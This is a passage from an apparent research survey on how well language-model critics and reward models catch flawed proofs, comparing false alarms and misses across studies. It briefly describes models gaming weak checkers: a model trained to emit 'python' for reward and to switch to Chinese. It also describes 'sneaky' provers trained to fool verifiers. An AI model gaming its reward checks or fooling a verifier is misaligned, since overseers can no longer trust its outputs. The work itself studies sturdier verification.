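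The strictest critics raised more false alarms on the hardest problems, but the lenient ones did not. On 31 doctoral-level problems, GPT-5.5 accepted only 53.3% of the valid proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 68.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.5%, no fewer than on the full set. The subset has only about 46 valid proofs, but the gap of more than 40 points between GPT-5.5 and the two lenient critics is too large to be noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic checking, reports that one critic in Zhou and colleagues' study of final answers rejected 0.6% of the correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter.

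### What the critics objected to

Kong and colleagues sorted the wrongful rejections into two classes. One is over-strict penalization, where the critic rejects a valid proof because it skips steps that readers normally fill in, or because of a presentation flaw that doesn't affect its validity. In one example, a proof used linearization, a standard method that replaces the equations near a point with a linear approximation, to show that a system is stable. The critic rejected it because it didn't repeat the routine derivation of the approximation.

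In interpretation mismatch, the critic adopts one reading of a definition and rejects an equivalent one. In one example, a critic checked a proof about the Borel sets, which are the sets that can be built from intervals by taking complements and countable unions and intersections. The critic expected the proof to start from open intervals, which exclude their endpoints, and rejected it for starting from closed intervals, which include them. Both starting points give the same sets. The closed interval from 0 to 1 is the intersection of the open intervals from −1/n to 1 + 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., and an open interval is likewise a countable union of closed ones.

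GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in this analysis, 94 of them because it was too strict. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17, 12 because it was too strict and 5 because of a mismatch in interpretation. However, it accepted 251 invalid proofs, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5. A stronger critic can apparently handle the equivalent definitions but still rejects proofs that leave out steps a human reader would fill in.

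The test's setup may explain some of the 94 rejections. The prompt told critics to accept any valid method and not to penalize reordered steps, different lemmas or correct shortcuts. It also told them to note gaps and to judge plausible but poorly justified steps "conservatively". Each critic had to list the problems it found, and a proof counted as rejected if the list included at least one substantive problem. A critic that considered a proof sound but mentioned a gap could therefore count as having rejected it.

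The experts also had to decide which small gaps were errors. They treated a proof as fully correct only if they found no error at all, and a slip in notation or a small missing justification could be one. For instance, a proof that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area defines a vector pointing to the right of the curve but uses the formula for one pointing to the left. The experts marked this as repairable and found the fatal flaw later, where the proof assumes that a shortest curve exists. Even without the later flaw, accepting this proof would have counted as missing an error under the answer key, while rejecting a similar proof over a detail the experts considered harmless would have counted as a false alarm.

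The same analysis suggests that GPT-5.5 is too strict about some gaps and too lenient about others. It rejected 94 proofs over gaps that didn't matter. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 65 had serious gaps (51 contained an unjustified leap and 14 left out a necessary part of the argument). Changing the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a critic would have to work out whether each missing step can be filled in, which may be as hard as proving the step.

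### Proofs in a minimal formal language

People can disagree about whether a gap in an ordinary mathematical proof is harmless. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, removed most of the room for disagreement by using proofs in which each line states a logical formula and names the earlier lines it follows from. A line might say that C8 is true whenever A2 is true and B5 is false, and cite two lemmas and a premise. A program can check whether the formula follows from the lines it cites.

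One set contains 300 such proofs, of which 247 are sound and 53 have a planted error. Half of the proofs have more than 71 steps. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, rejected all 300, so its verdicts gave no information about which proofs were sound. Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 behaved in almost the same way. If the models had been scored only on the share of flawed proofs they rejected, all three would have had a perfect score.

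Reasoning models did much better. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the sound proofs and 91% of the flawed ones, though it identified the faulty step in only 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted no flawed proof and, going by its published accuracy, rejected only about 2% of the sound ones. DeepSeek's reasoning model missed 28 of the 53 errors and rejected roughly a sixth of the sound proofs. Across all the models, false alarms outnumbered misses, but there were also nearly five times as many sound proofs as flawed ones.

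The critics raised these false alarms because they misjudged whether a formula followed, lost track of an earlier line or applied a rule that the language doesn't have. Disagreement about how much detail a proof needs can't be the cause, since the rules determine that. For the strongest models, accuracy depended little on the number of steps, at least up to about 150, so length was not the main cause.

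### Alternative solutions and reward models

PRMBench seems to show that critics handle alternative solutions easily. For 165 of its items, Song and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solve problems that already had a reference solution, then filtered out incorrect or unreasonable results. On these items, language models acting as critics scored 98 to 100, process reward models 86.1 to 99.8, and human volunteers 96.2.

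However, a critic that accepts every step would score 100, because these solutions contain no errors. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 here, although its overall PRMBench score of 49.4 is about what guessing would give. The scores appear to be F1 scores for correct steps, which understate how often critics reject correct steps. If so, the process reward model with the lowest score, 86.1, rejected about 24% of the correct steps, while GPT-4o, with 99.2, rejected under 2%.

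GPT-4o rejected 17.1% of the correct steps in solutions that also contained errors, a much higher rate than in fully correct solutions. Finding one error may have made it more likely to reject other steps, or it may have rejected later steps because they relied on the error. Either way, a critic's false-alarm rate on fully correct solutions can differ greatly from its rate on correct steps in flawed ones.

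Reward models that give a whole solution one score can be far stricter. Gupta and Joshi conclude that checkers built on language models usually lean toward acceptance, but they cite Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM as an exception. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, a study of how to train models with unreliable rewards. They took about 1,500 correct answers to school word problems and corrupted half by changing numbers. AceMath accepted 2.0% of the corrupted answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. A second reward model, based on Llama 3.1, accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%. On programming problems, a third accepted 53% of the corrupted answers and rejected 23.3% of the correct ones.

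AceMath produces a continuous score, which the researchers turned into a verdict by setting a cutoff. It separated the two groups much better than the Llama-based model did (d' of 2.3 versus 1.2). If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a milder cutoff would have brought both of its error rates to about 12%. Its 39.2% false-rejection rate is therefore partly a result of the cutoff. It is also weak evidence about reasoning-model critics, which read a solution and explain their verdict. Changed numbers are among the easiest errors to catch, so AceMath's miss rate on natural errors could be much higher than 2%.

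### How much evidence concerns unusual steps

Most of these results concern correct work in general, not unusual steps in particular. Kong and colleagues selected proofs that a checker was uncertain about, but a proof can cause uncertainty because it is hard, badly written or unusual. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used proofs adapted from the output of automatic provers. Few people would write proofs in this style, but nearly all the items share it, so we can't tell from the test whether the style caused any rejections. The alternative solutions in PRMBench differ from the reference solutions but may use standard methods.

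There is little direct evidence on how critics treat unusual steps. It consists mainly of individual cases, such as the closed intervals and the matrix with zeros on its diagonal, and of Kong and colleagues' count of five rejections by one model for interpretation mismatch. None of the experiments described here replaced a correct step with an equally correct but rarer one and measured whether reasoning-model critics rejected the rarer one more often.

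Checkers that follow fixed rules can reject correct answers because of their form. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which correct final answers were rewritten in mathematically identical forms. Depending on configuration, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and they had most often been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. These checkers compare an answer with a reference and don't follow an argument, so the results don't show that language models are equally rigid. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing a solution hardly changed the scores from the reward models they tested, but a rephrased solution still uses the same method.

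A direct test would need sound proofs of the same statement by a common method and a rare one, matched for length and difficulty, and a flawed version of each. Without the flawed versions, the test could not distinguish a critic that is stricter on all proofs by rare methods from one that cannot tell good proofs from bad when the method is rare.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, which compares the quality of correct proofs, collected published human solutions to competition problems and used a language model to group them by technique. It then asked models to solve each problem with a given technique and checked whether the proof was correct and used that technique. A technique that appears in only one human solution could serve as the rare method, as long as experts confirmed that the proof was sound. If a critic's verdict decided which proofs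 were correct instead, the test would leave out the correct proofs that critics wrongly reject.

### When strictness helps and when it hurts

A good argument for strictness is that a skipped step is more suspect in a machine-written proof. When a specialist skips a step, readers assume that the specialist could fill it in. That assumption is weaker for a language model, which can write "clearly" before a false claim as easily as before a true one. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, takes this view in its grading instructions. The models had been told not to skip steps or call them trivial, so graders were to assume that a model that did so didn't know how to derive the step. The same instructions tolerate a computational slip that is easy to fix or a missing case that is easy to prove, so a proof could pass there and still contain an error according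 to Kong and colleagues' labels. How strict a critic should be therefore depends on which standard is chosen.

In practice, critics may also miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic reviewed another model's answer before a judge gave a verdict. In every pairing of models, the critic endorsed wrong answers more often than it made up objections to correct ones. The study suggests that judges accepted wrong answers because they did too little work and rejected correct ones because they did the wrong work. If that holds more widely, making a critic work longer may reduce its misses without reducing its false alarms.

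In training, a miss usually does more damage than a false alarm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that compared two equally weak reward signals for a code-writing model. The model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's mistakes were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no mistakes. Misses are especially harmful if the model can learn to cause them. In another experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

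But consistent false alarms also affect what a model learns. When one checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. A critic that always rejected a certain kind of valid proof would presumably train a model to stop writing such proofs.

The experiments with AceMath also count against the simple rule that strict rewards are safer. El Mansouri and colleagues used each reward model to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on school problems. It reached 52.5% accuracy with AceMath and 64.0% with the Llama-based reward model, which had more than ten times AceMath's miss rate on corrupted answers. With the true answers as the reward, it reached 65.7%. A small Qwen model also did worse with AceMath, by 1.7 points. AceMath's low miss rate on planted errors didn't make it better for training, but strictness may not be the reason, since AceMath could have missed many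 of the natural errors that these models made during training.

How much a critic's strictness burdens its readers depends on how many of its complaints are real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed and critics perform as they did on AdvancedMathBench. GPT-5.5 would raise about 263 complaints, 55 of which would correctly describe a real flaw. Claude Opus 4.8 would raise about 70, and 35 would correctly describe one. GPT-5.5 would thus correctly explain 20 more flaws but raise 158 more false alarms. Both critics would probably raise fewer false alarms on proofs that were not selected for being hard to judge, but a reader who has dismissed three or four complaints in a row may stop reading the next one carefully. *Theorist Toolbox*, whose author sorted a critic's findings by hand, names this sorting as a possible point of failure but does not measure it.

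Strictness makes more sense when a person examines each objection than when rejected proofs are discarded without review. Nie and colleagues set their limit on false alarms for the second case. If GPT-5.5 filtered doctoral-level proofs and rejected valid ones as often as it did on AdvancedMathBench, it would discard 47 of every 100 valid proofs.

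## What makes critics harder to fool, and at what cost

A stricter critic also rejects more sound work, so a useful remedy has to raise d' or move the mistakes to where they do less harm. Besides warnings about particular biases, researchers have tried repeating checks, allowing more reasoning, checking single steps or alleged errors, and training critics against models that try to fool them. These remedies usually need more computing, and one of them can make the solver much less accurate.

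### Accepting only what every pass accepts

A simple remedy is to run the critic k times on the same solution and accept the solution only if every pass accepts it. Suppose that a single pass has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, and that the passes are independent, so that a mistake on one pass doesn't make the same mistake likelier on the next. A flawed solution then gets through only if all k passes miss the error, and a sound one survives only if no pass raises a false alarm:

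miss rate = m^k

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If one pass misses 50% of flawed solutions and rejects 5% of sound ones, eight passes lower the miss rate to 0.4% and raise the false-alarm rate to 34%. If 100 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, one pass lets through 50 flawed solutions and rejects 45 sound ones. Eight passes would let through fewer than one flawed solution and reject about 303 sound ones.

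The critic would also have become better at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, with d' rising from 1.6 to 3.1. If it rejected a solution only when at least two of the eight passes found an error, it would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, missing 3.5% of the flawed solutions and rejecting 5.7% of the sound ones.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, explain why majority voting catches fewer errors than rejecting a proof whenever any one pass rejects it. A single pass may be unlikely to notice a subtle error, and a majority vote discards the few passes that do. If each pass catches an error 30% of the time, five independent passes catch it 16% of the time by majority vote and 83% of the time if one rejection is enough. In their test on Olympiad proofs, majority voting changed almost nothing.

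The preferred version reads the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. With GPT-5-mini and up to seven checks per proof, the miss rate fell from about 32% to 16%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 14.3%. Sensitivity (d') rose from 1.9 to 2.1, a much smaller gain than independent passes would have given.

Some of the added false alarms were not mistakes. Huang and colleagues reread a sample of rejected proofs that human graders had given full marks. In nine of GPT-5's 20 rejections, the critic had found a critical error that the graders had overlooked. Another nine objections concerned minor slips, and two made no sense. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections made no sense, so repeated checks mostly gave this model more chances to produce a baseless objection. The researchers did not search the accepted proofs for errors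 that both the graders and the critic had missed, so their corrections could only improve a critic's score.

### Why repeated passes agree

Repeated passes by the same model are far from independent. Mahmud had three models judge each of the 228 Verilog modules five times, with enough randomness that the answers could differ. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules. Taking the majority vote never raised accuracy, and lowered it by up to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 was wrong about 16% of the time on a single pass, and it was wrong on all five passes for 28 of the 228 modules. If its errors had been independent across passes, that would have happened on about one module in 10,000.

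Different models also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, both from 2026, measure how much evidence a panel of models provides. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation ρ, then k judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were worth 3.5, and using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. These judges labeled short texts or compared answers, so the figures may differ for critics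 that read proofs.

Even so, a mixed panel can help a little. In Mahmud's test, the best vote among three models from different companies was right on 98.2% of the modules, but Mahmud could identify that trio only after seeing the results. A trio chosen without that knowledge scored 97.4%, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 alone. Disagreement between models was more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were wrong on only two, so an engineer could run the expensive simulation on just the other nine.

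### Repeated checks in working systems

Kong and colleagues trained a critic in stages from the small model Intern-S2-Preview-35B to grade proofs for their benchmark. They then required eight passes to agree before the critic accepted a proof. The table gives its error rates on 94 proofs held out of training, and the d' calculated from those rates.

| Stage | Flawed proofs missed | Sound proofs rejected | d' |
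|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 32.7% | 34.5% | 0.8 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% | 1.0 |
| More expert-labeled hard proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% | 1.0 |
| Repaired proofs added as sound examples | 23.0% | 18.6% | 1.6 |
| Eight passes that must all accept | 15.0% | 20.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 20.0% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

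The eight passes mostly repeated one another, so the miss rate fell by only 8 points and the false-alarm rate rose by only 2. If the passes had been independent, the miss rate would have fallen almost to zero and the false-alarm rate would have risen to 81%. The drop in the miss rate may be larger here than on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which the original model's verdicts varied.

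Adding sound examples helped more than the extra passes. The expert-labeled hard proofs were mostly flawed, and training on them made the critic stricter without improving d'. The team then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, checked the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as sound examples. The false-alarm rate fell by more than half, while the miss rate rose by less than 3 points. A repaired proof is much like the flawed original, so the critic probably had to attend to the flaw itself. The critic's lead over GPT-5.5 may come partly from training on the same experts' view of which gaps matter. With only 94 proofs, small differences between stages are unreliable.

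The proof-writing system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a stricter rule, accepting an Olympiad proof only if it passes all 16 judgments, eight from each of two versions of the Nemotron model. This rule let through about 1% of the incorrect proofs. Requiring only 14 of 16 raised that to 17% and admitted one incorrect proof for every correct one it recovered. The second version helped because it was trained differently. It rejected six of the eight incorrect proofs that the first version had accepted, while a third version rejected only two.

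Such strictness makes sense in this system because a false alarm does little harm, while accepting a flawed proof ends the search. A wrongly rejected proof usually stays among the best candidates for revision, and the system can still submit it if nothing better turns up.

The same rule does badly when rejection is final. Nie and colleagues cap the share of sound solutions that a critic may reject, and they tried rejecting any solution that received at least one rejection in 16 votes. With both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5-mini, the rule exceeded even a 10% cap on two of three test sets. On the third, the Olympiad answers from Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5-mini stayed within the cap and rejected 82.9% of the flawed answers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* notes that extra passes under this rule can only add rejections, so choosing the number of passes means choosing how strict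 the critic is.

### More thinking, and thinking before the verdict

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make critics harder to fool. Mahmud ran Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended thinking, and it judged 222 of the 228 modules correctly both times. It had little room to improve on the full set, but its accuracy was also the same, 88.6%, on the 22 pairs that were hardest for most models. In PRMBench, extended reasoning made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient without improving its d' on deceptive steps. In the Olympiad tests by Huang and colleagues, repeated checks improved GPT-5-mini more than longer reasoning did for the same amount of computing.

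The order of the output matters more for models that don't reason before they answer. In the standard prompt, Mahmud asked for the verdict first and then a short reason. In a second prompt, Mahmud asked for the reason first and told the model to trace the circuit's behavior step by step. The table gives the results for the five critics whose error rates changed most.

| Critic | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | d' |
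|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% → 8.8% | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.9 → 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 14.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% | 1.9 → 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% → 3.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% | 2.1 → 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% → 3.5% | 28.9% → 19.3% | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% → 36.0% | 41.2% → 28.9% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

Gemma 4 improved outright, rejecting far fewer correct modules without missing more bugs. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B mainly became more lenient. GPT-4.1 was in between, missing eight more bugs but raising 45 fewer false alarms.

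Mahmud tested the two changes separately and together on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict made the answers about three times as long and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13 points. In 15 cases under the standard prompt, a model contradicted its verdict in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, approved a module and then worked out that the circuit did the opposite of what the specification required. The models gave the right verdict in all 15 cases when the reason came first.

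Putting the explanation before the verdict helped little for models that already reasoned at length, and gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse. These models already gave their verdicts after reasoning, so the new order could not add much.

### Writing out each step

Sun has the critic expand a proof instead of asking it whether the proof is wrong. The critic splits the proof into steps and writes a more detailed derivation of each one that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It must list what each step takes from the proof, which outside results it uses and which routine rules it applies. It must also give a proof or a precise source for every outside result and confirm that the conditions hold.

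Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the expansion is complete, or "flawed" when the critic can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. A separate prompt is then used to judge whether the alleged flaw is real or only a quibble. If it is a quibble, the step returns to "open". The critic accepts the proof only if it verifies every step. It rejects the proof when it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive rounds.

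These rules address two weaknesses found in tests of critics. The critic may not replace the original inference with a different argument, which should keep it from repairing a flawed proof while reading it, as critics did with the VAIR solutions. It must also look for the premises that a step needs, not only judge what is written.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 10 flawed and 11 sound, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without Codex, a tool that lets it work as an agent. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the critic also identified a wrong step. The table shows averages over three runs.

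| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex reads the whole proof | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex checks one sentence at a time | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex expands and confirms each step | 10.0 | 8.0 |

The full method caught all ten flawed proofs, including one that all three simpler methods accepted in every run. But plain sentence-by-sentence checking was just as accurate overall, and both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. The full method caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more valid one, so most of the gain may come from reading in small pieces. With only ten flawed proofs in the test, the full method's true miss rate could also be more than 20%.

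The three sound proofs that the method rejected relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. The critic rejected two of them over the matrix with zeros on its diagonal. In the third, it objected that a certain group might not be a group of matrices, though researchers in that area assume that it is. It accepted this proof when Sun supplied the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. By default, the critic rejects whatever it can't verify, which protects against hidden premises but also leads it to reject some sound proofs written for specialists.

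The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may recall discussions of them from its training. Sun discarded runs whose logs showed this. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects it had learned the answers. That is possible, but nobody has shown that the longer procedure would beat this prompt on new proofs.

### Proposing errors and confirming them separately

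Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, also checks whether alleged flaws are real, on the idea that judging a specific complaint is easier than finding an error somewhere in a long solution. In one test, they measured how well gpt-oss-120b's scores separated good from bad, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole research-level proofs and 0.90 on individual complaints about them. The comparison is loose because many complaints were probably easy to dismiss.

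The system divides a solution into halves and quarters, and a model lists possible errors in the whole and in each part. The model always has the full solution in view, so it can see definitions made elsewhere. The system then uses a second prompt to classify each alleged error 16 times as unreal, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one alleged error receives, and the system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. Several weak allegations therefore can't add up to a rejection, which limits the damage when the first stage lists too many possible errors.

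The table shows the share of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could reject no more than 5% of the sound ones.

| Test set | 16 votes on the whole solution | Errors proposed, then confirmed | Same, with a trained confirming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Olympiad answers from Pandit and colleagues | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

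GPT-5-mini also improved on all three sets, most on the Putnam solutions, where its rate rose from 58.1% to 82.9%. Because the cap is the same in each column, the gains come from missing fewer errors, not from being stricter. Nie and colleagues found no such gain from more votes on whole solutions. When they raised the number from 16 to 64, the rate on the Putnam set went from 41.4% to 39.7%. OSVerify uses a lot of computing, roughly 187,000 tokens for one Olympiad answer, about half of them to confirm errors. But on the Putnam set, it was already far ahead of voting when both were limited to about 128,000 tokens per solution.

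The Putnam results need some caution because the sound solutions are official ones written by people and the flawed ones come from language models, so the groups differ in style as well as correctness. The team trained the confirming model by reinforcement learning, largely on Putnam material. It gained 19 points over the untrained version on Putnam but only 4 on First Proof. Training may have taught it to tolerate the terse style of official solutions.

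The sets are also small. First Proof has 35 sound solutions, so a 5% cap on wrongful rejections permits only one, and the true rate could still exceed 10%. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for scoring, so they ran another Putnam test with thresholds set on 100 separate sound solutions. At a 5% cap, voting on whole solutions could reject nothing, because some of those 100 sound solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 flawed solutions and 2 of the 50 sound ones. At a 10% cap, voting rejected 17 flawed solutions and 1 sound one, while OSVerify rejected 47 flawed and 3 sound.

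If only one solution in ten were sound, an expert without a critic would have to read ten solutions on average to find a sound one. The formula for reading effort gives 7.5 with voting at the 10% cap and 3.1 with OSVerify at the 5% cap.

OSVerify can't reject a solution for an error that the first stage never proposes. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of further gain on the Olympiad answers to this limit, since the untrained model already confirmed nearly all the real errors it received. They also found that five of the 42 answers labeled sound were flawed, including one that appealed to a theorem that doesn't exist. Earlier tests on these answers would have counted an objection to that one as a false alarm.

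A confirmed error doesn't always make a result false. OSVerify found genuine mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's mathematics preprints, but the main conclusions survived revision. A filter that discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected all 11.

### Training against a generator of plausible errors

A critic trained on a fixed set of planted errors may learn only those errors. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, therefore train the critic and the source of its errors together. One model, the generator, receives a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it to be wrong. The other, a process reward model, judges whether the rewritten step is correct. Both start from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and receive these rewards:

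| Rewritten step | Verdict | Generator's reward | Process reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Accepted | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Rejected | −1 | −1 |

The generator earns a reward only for errors that the process reward model misses, so it has to write subtler ones as that model learns to catch obvious mistakes. On a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, later misread the rule for doubling, and finally took a simple average of two probabilities that needed different weights. The last error is like averaging 60 km/h and 40 km/h when the time spent at each speed differs.

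Half of the steps in the process reward model's training data are correct, so it can't do well by rejecting everything. The data also includes errors from earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model stays able to catch them. Training alternates between the reward model and the generator, updating one five times while the other stays fixed.

Juneja and colleagues mainly measured how much a solver improved when it used the trained model to choose among attempts at each step. They compared the model with ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on data from an automated search, using four solvers and five mathematics sets. They report an average gain of 3.4 points, and 5.3 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance problems unlike the training data. Averaging the individual scores they list gives smaller gains, about 2.3 and 3.1 points. On university science problems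 the gain was 1.2 to 1.7 points. The method therefore transfers to unseen kinds of problem, but the effect is modest.

Solver accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake became rarer. On a subset of PRM800K, the trained model had higher precision and recall against human labels than competing models, which suggests that it was not just stricter. However, one of the examples may be a false alarm counted as a success. A solution canceled a common factor from a fraction at x = 1, where the numerator and denominator both approach zero, and reached the accepted answer. ReST-MCTS passed the step, while the new model flagged it as division by zero. But the expression has no value at x = 1, so the accepted answer is presumably a limit, and the cancellation is valid for a limit.

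The labels could also encourage false alarms. An automatic check decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. A correct step that uses a different method may fail that comparison, and the process reward model would then learn to reject such steps. Juneja and colleagues did not test unusual correct steps.

The critic still missed theorems applied outside their conditions. It accepted the use of an alternating series test on a series whose terms don't alternate, and of Jensen's inequality on a function that isn't concave. The researchers suspect that the generator was too small to produce such errors, so the critic never trained on them. In a comparison of model sizes, enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the process reward model. Adversarial training takes more compute than training on a fixed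 set, but it doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished critic.

### Training solvers to write checkable solutions

Prover-verifier games also train a critic against an opponent, but they train the solver too, so that its solutions become easier to check. In the usual version, the solver, called the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each is correct. The prover sometimes plays a helpful role, earning rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and sometimes a sneaky one, earning them for wrong solutions that do. The verifier learns from both kinds of solution.

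The game aims for two properties. Completeness means the verifier accepts the prover's solution whenever its answer is correct. Soundness means no argument for a wrong answer convinces the verifier. Soundness is much stronger than a low miss rate on a test set, because it covers every argument an opponent could write.

This training can make the prover less accurate. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover this way on school mathematics, and it answered 60% of the problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. They call the difference the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid it by using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They first train a solver only for accuracy and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each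 solution in a form the verifier can check and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and writes a persuasive case for a different one.

| System | Accuracy on school problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test cases, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly here partly because its prover could not reason before writing the proof. All the models were small and old, with Llama 2 as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as verifier.

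The verifier appears to have become harder to fool, since the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round of training than in the first. But Kim and Lee did not report the verifier's miss and false-alarm rates on errors from other sources, and they did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

Solutions in the game are also scored only by their final answers. The verifier therefore learns to accept translations that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, so this training would not help with solutions like those in VAIR and might make the verifier worse at catching them. The translator, like the rewriting model in Theoria, can also supply a sound argument that the solver never made.
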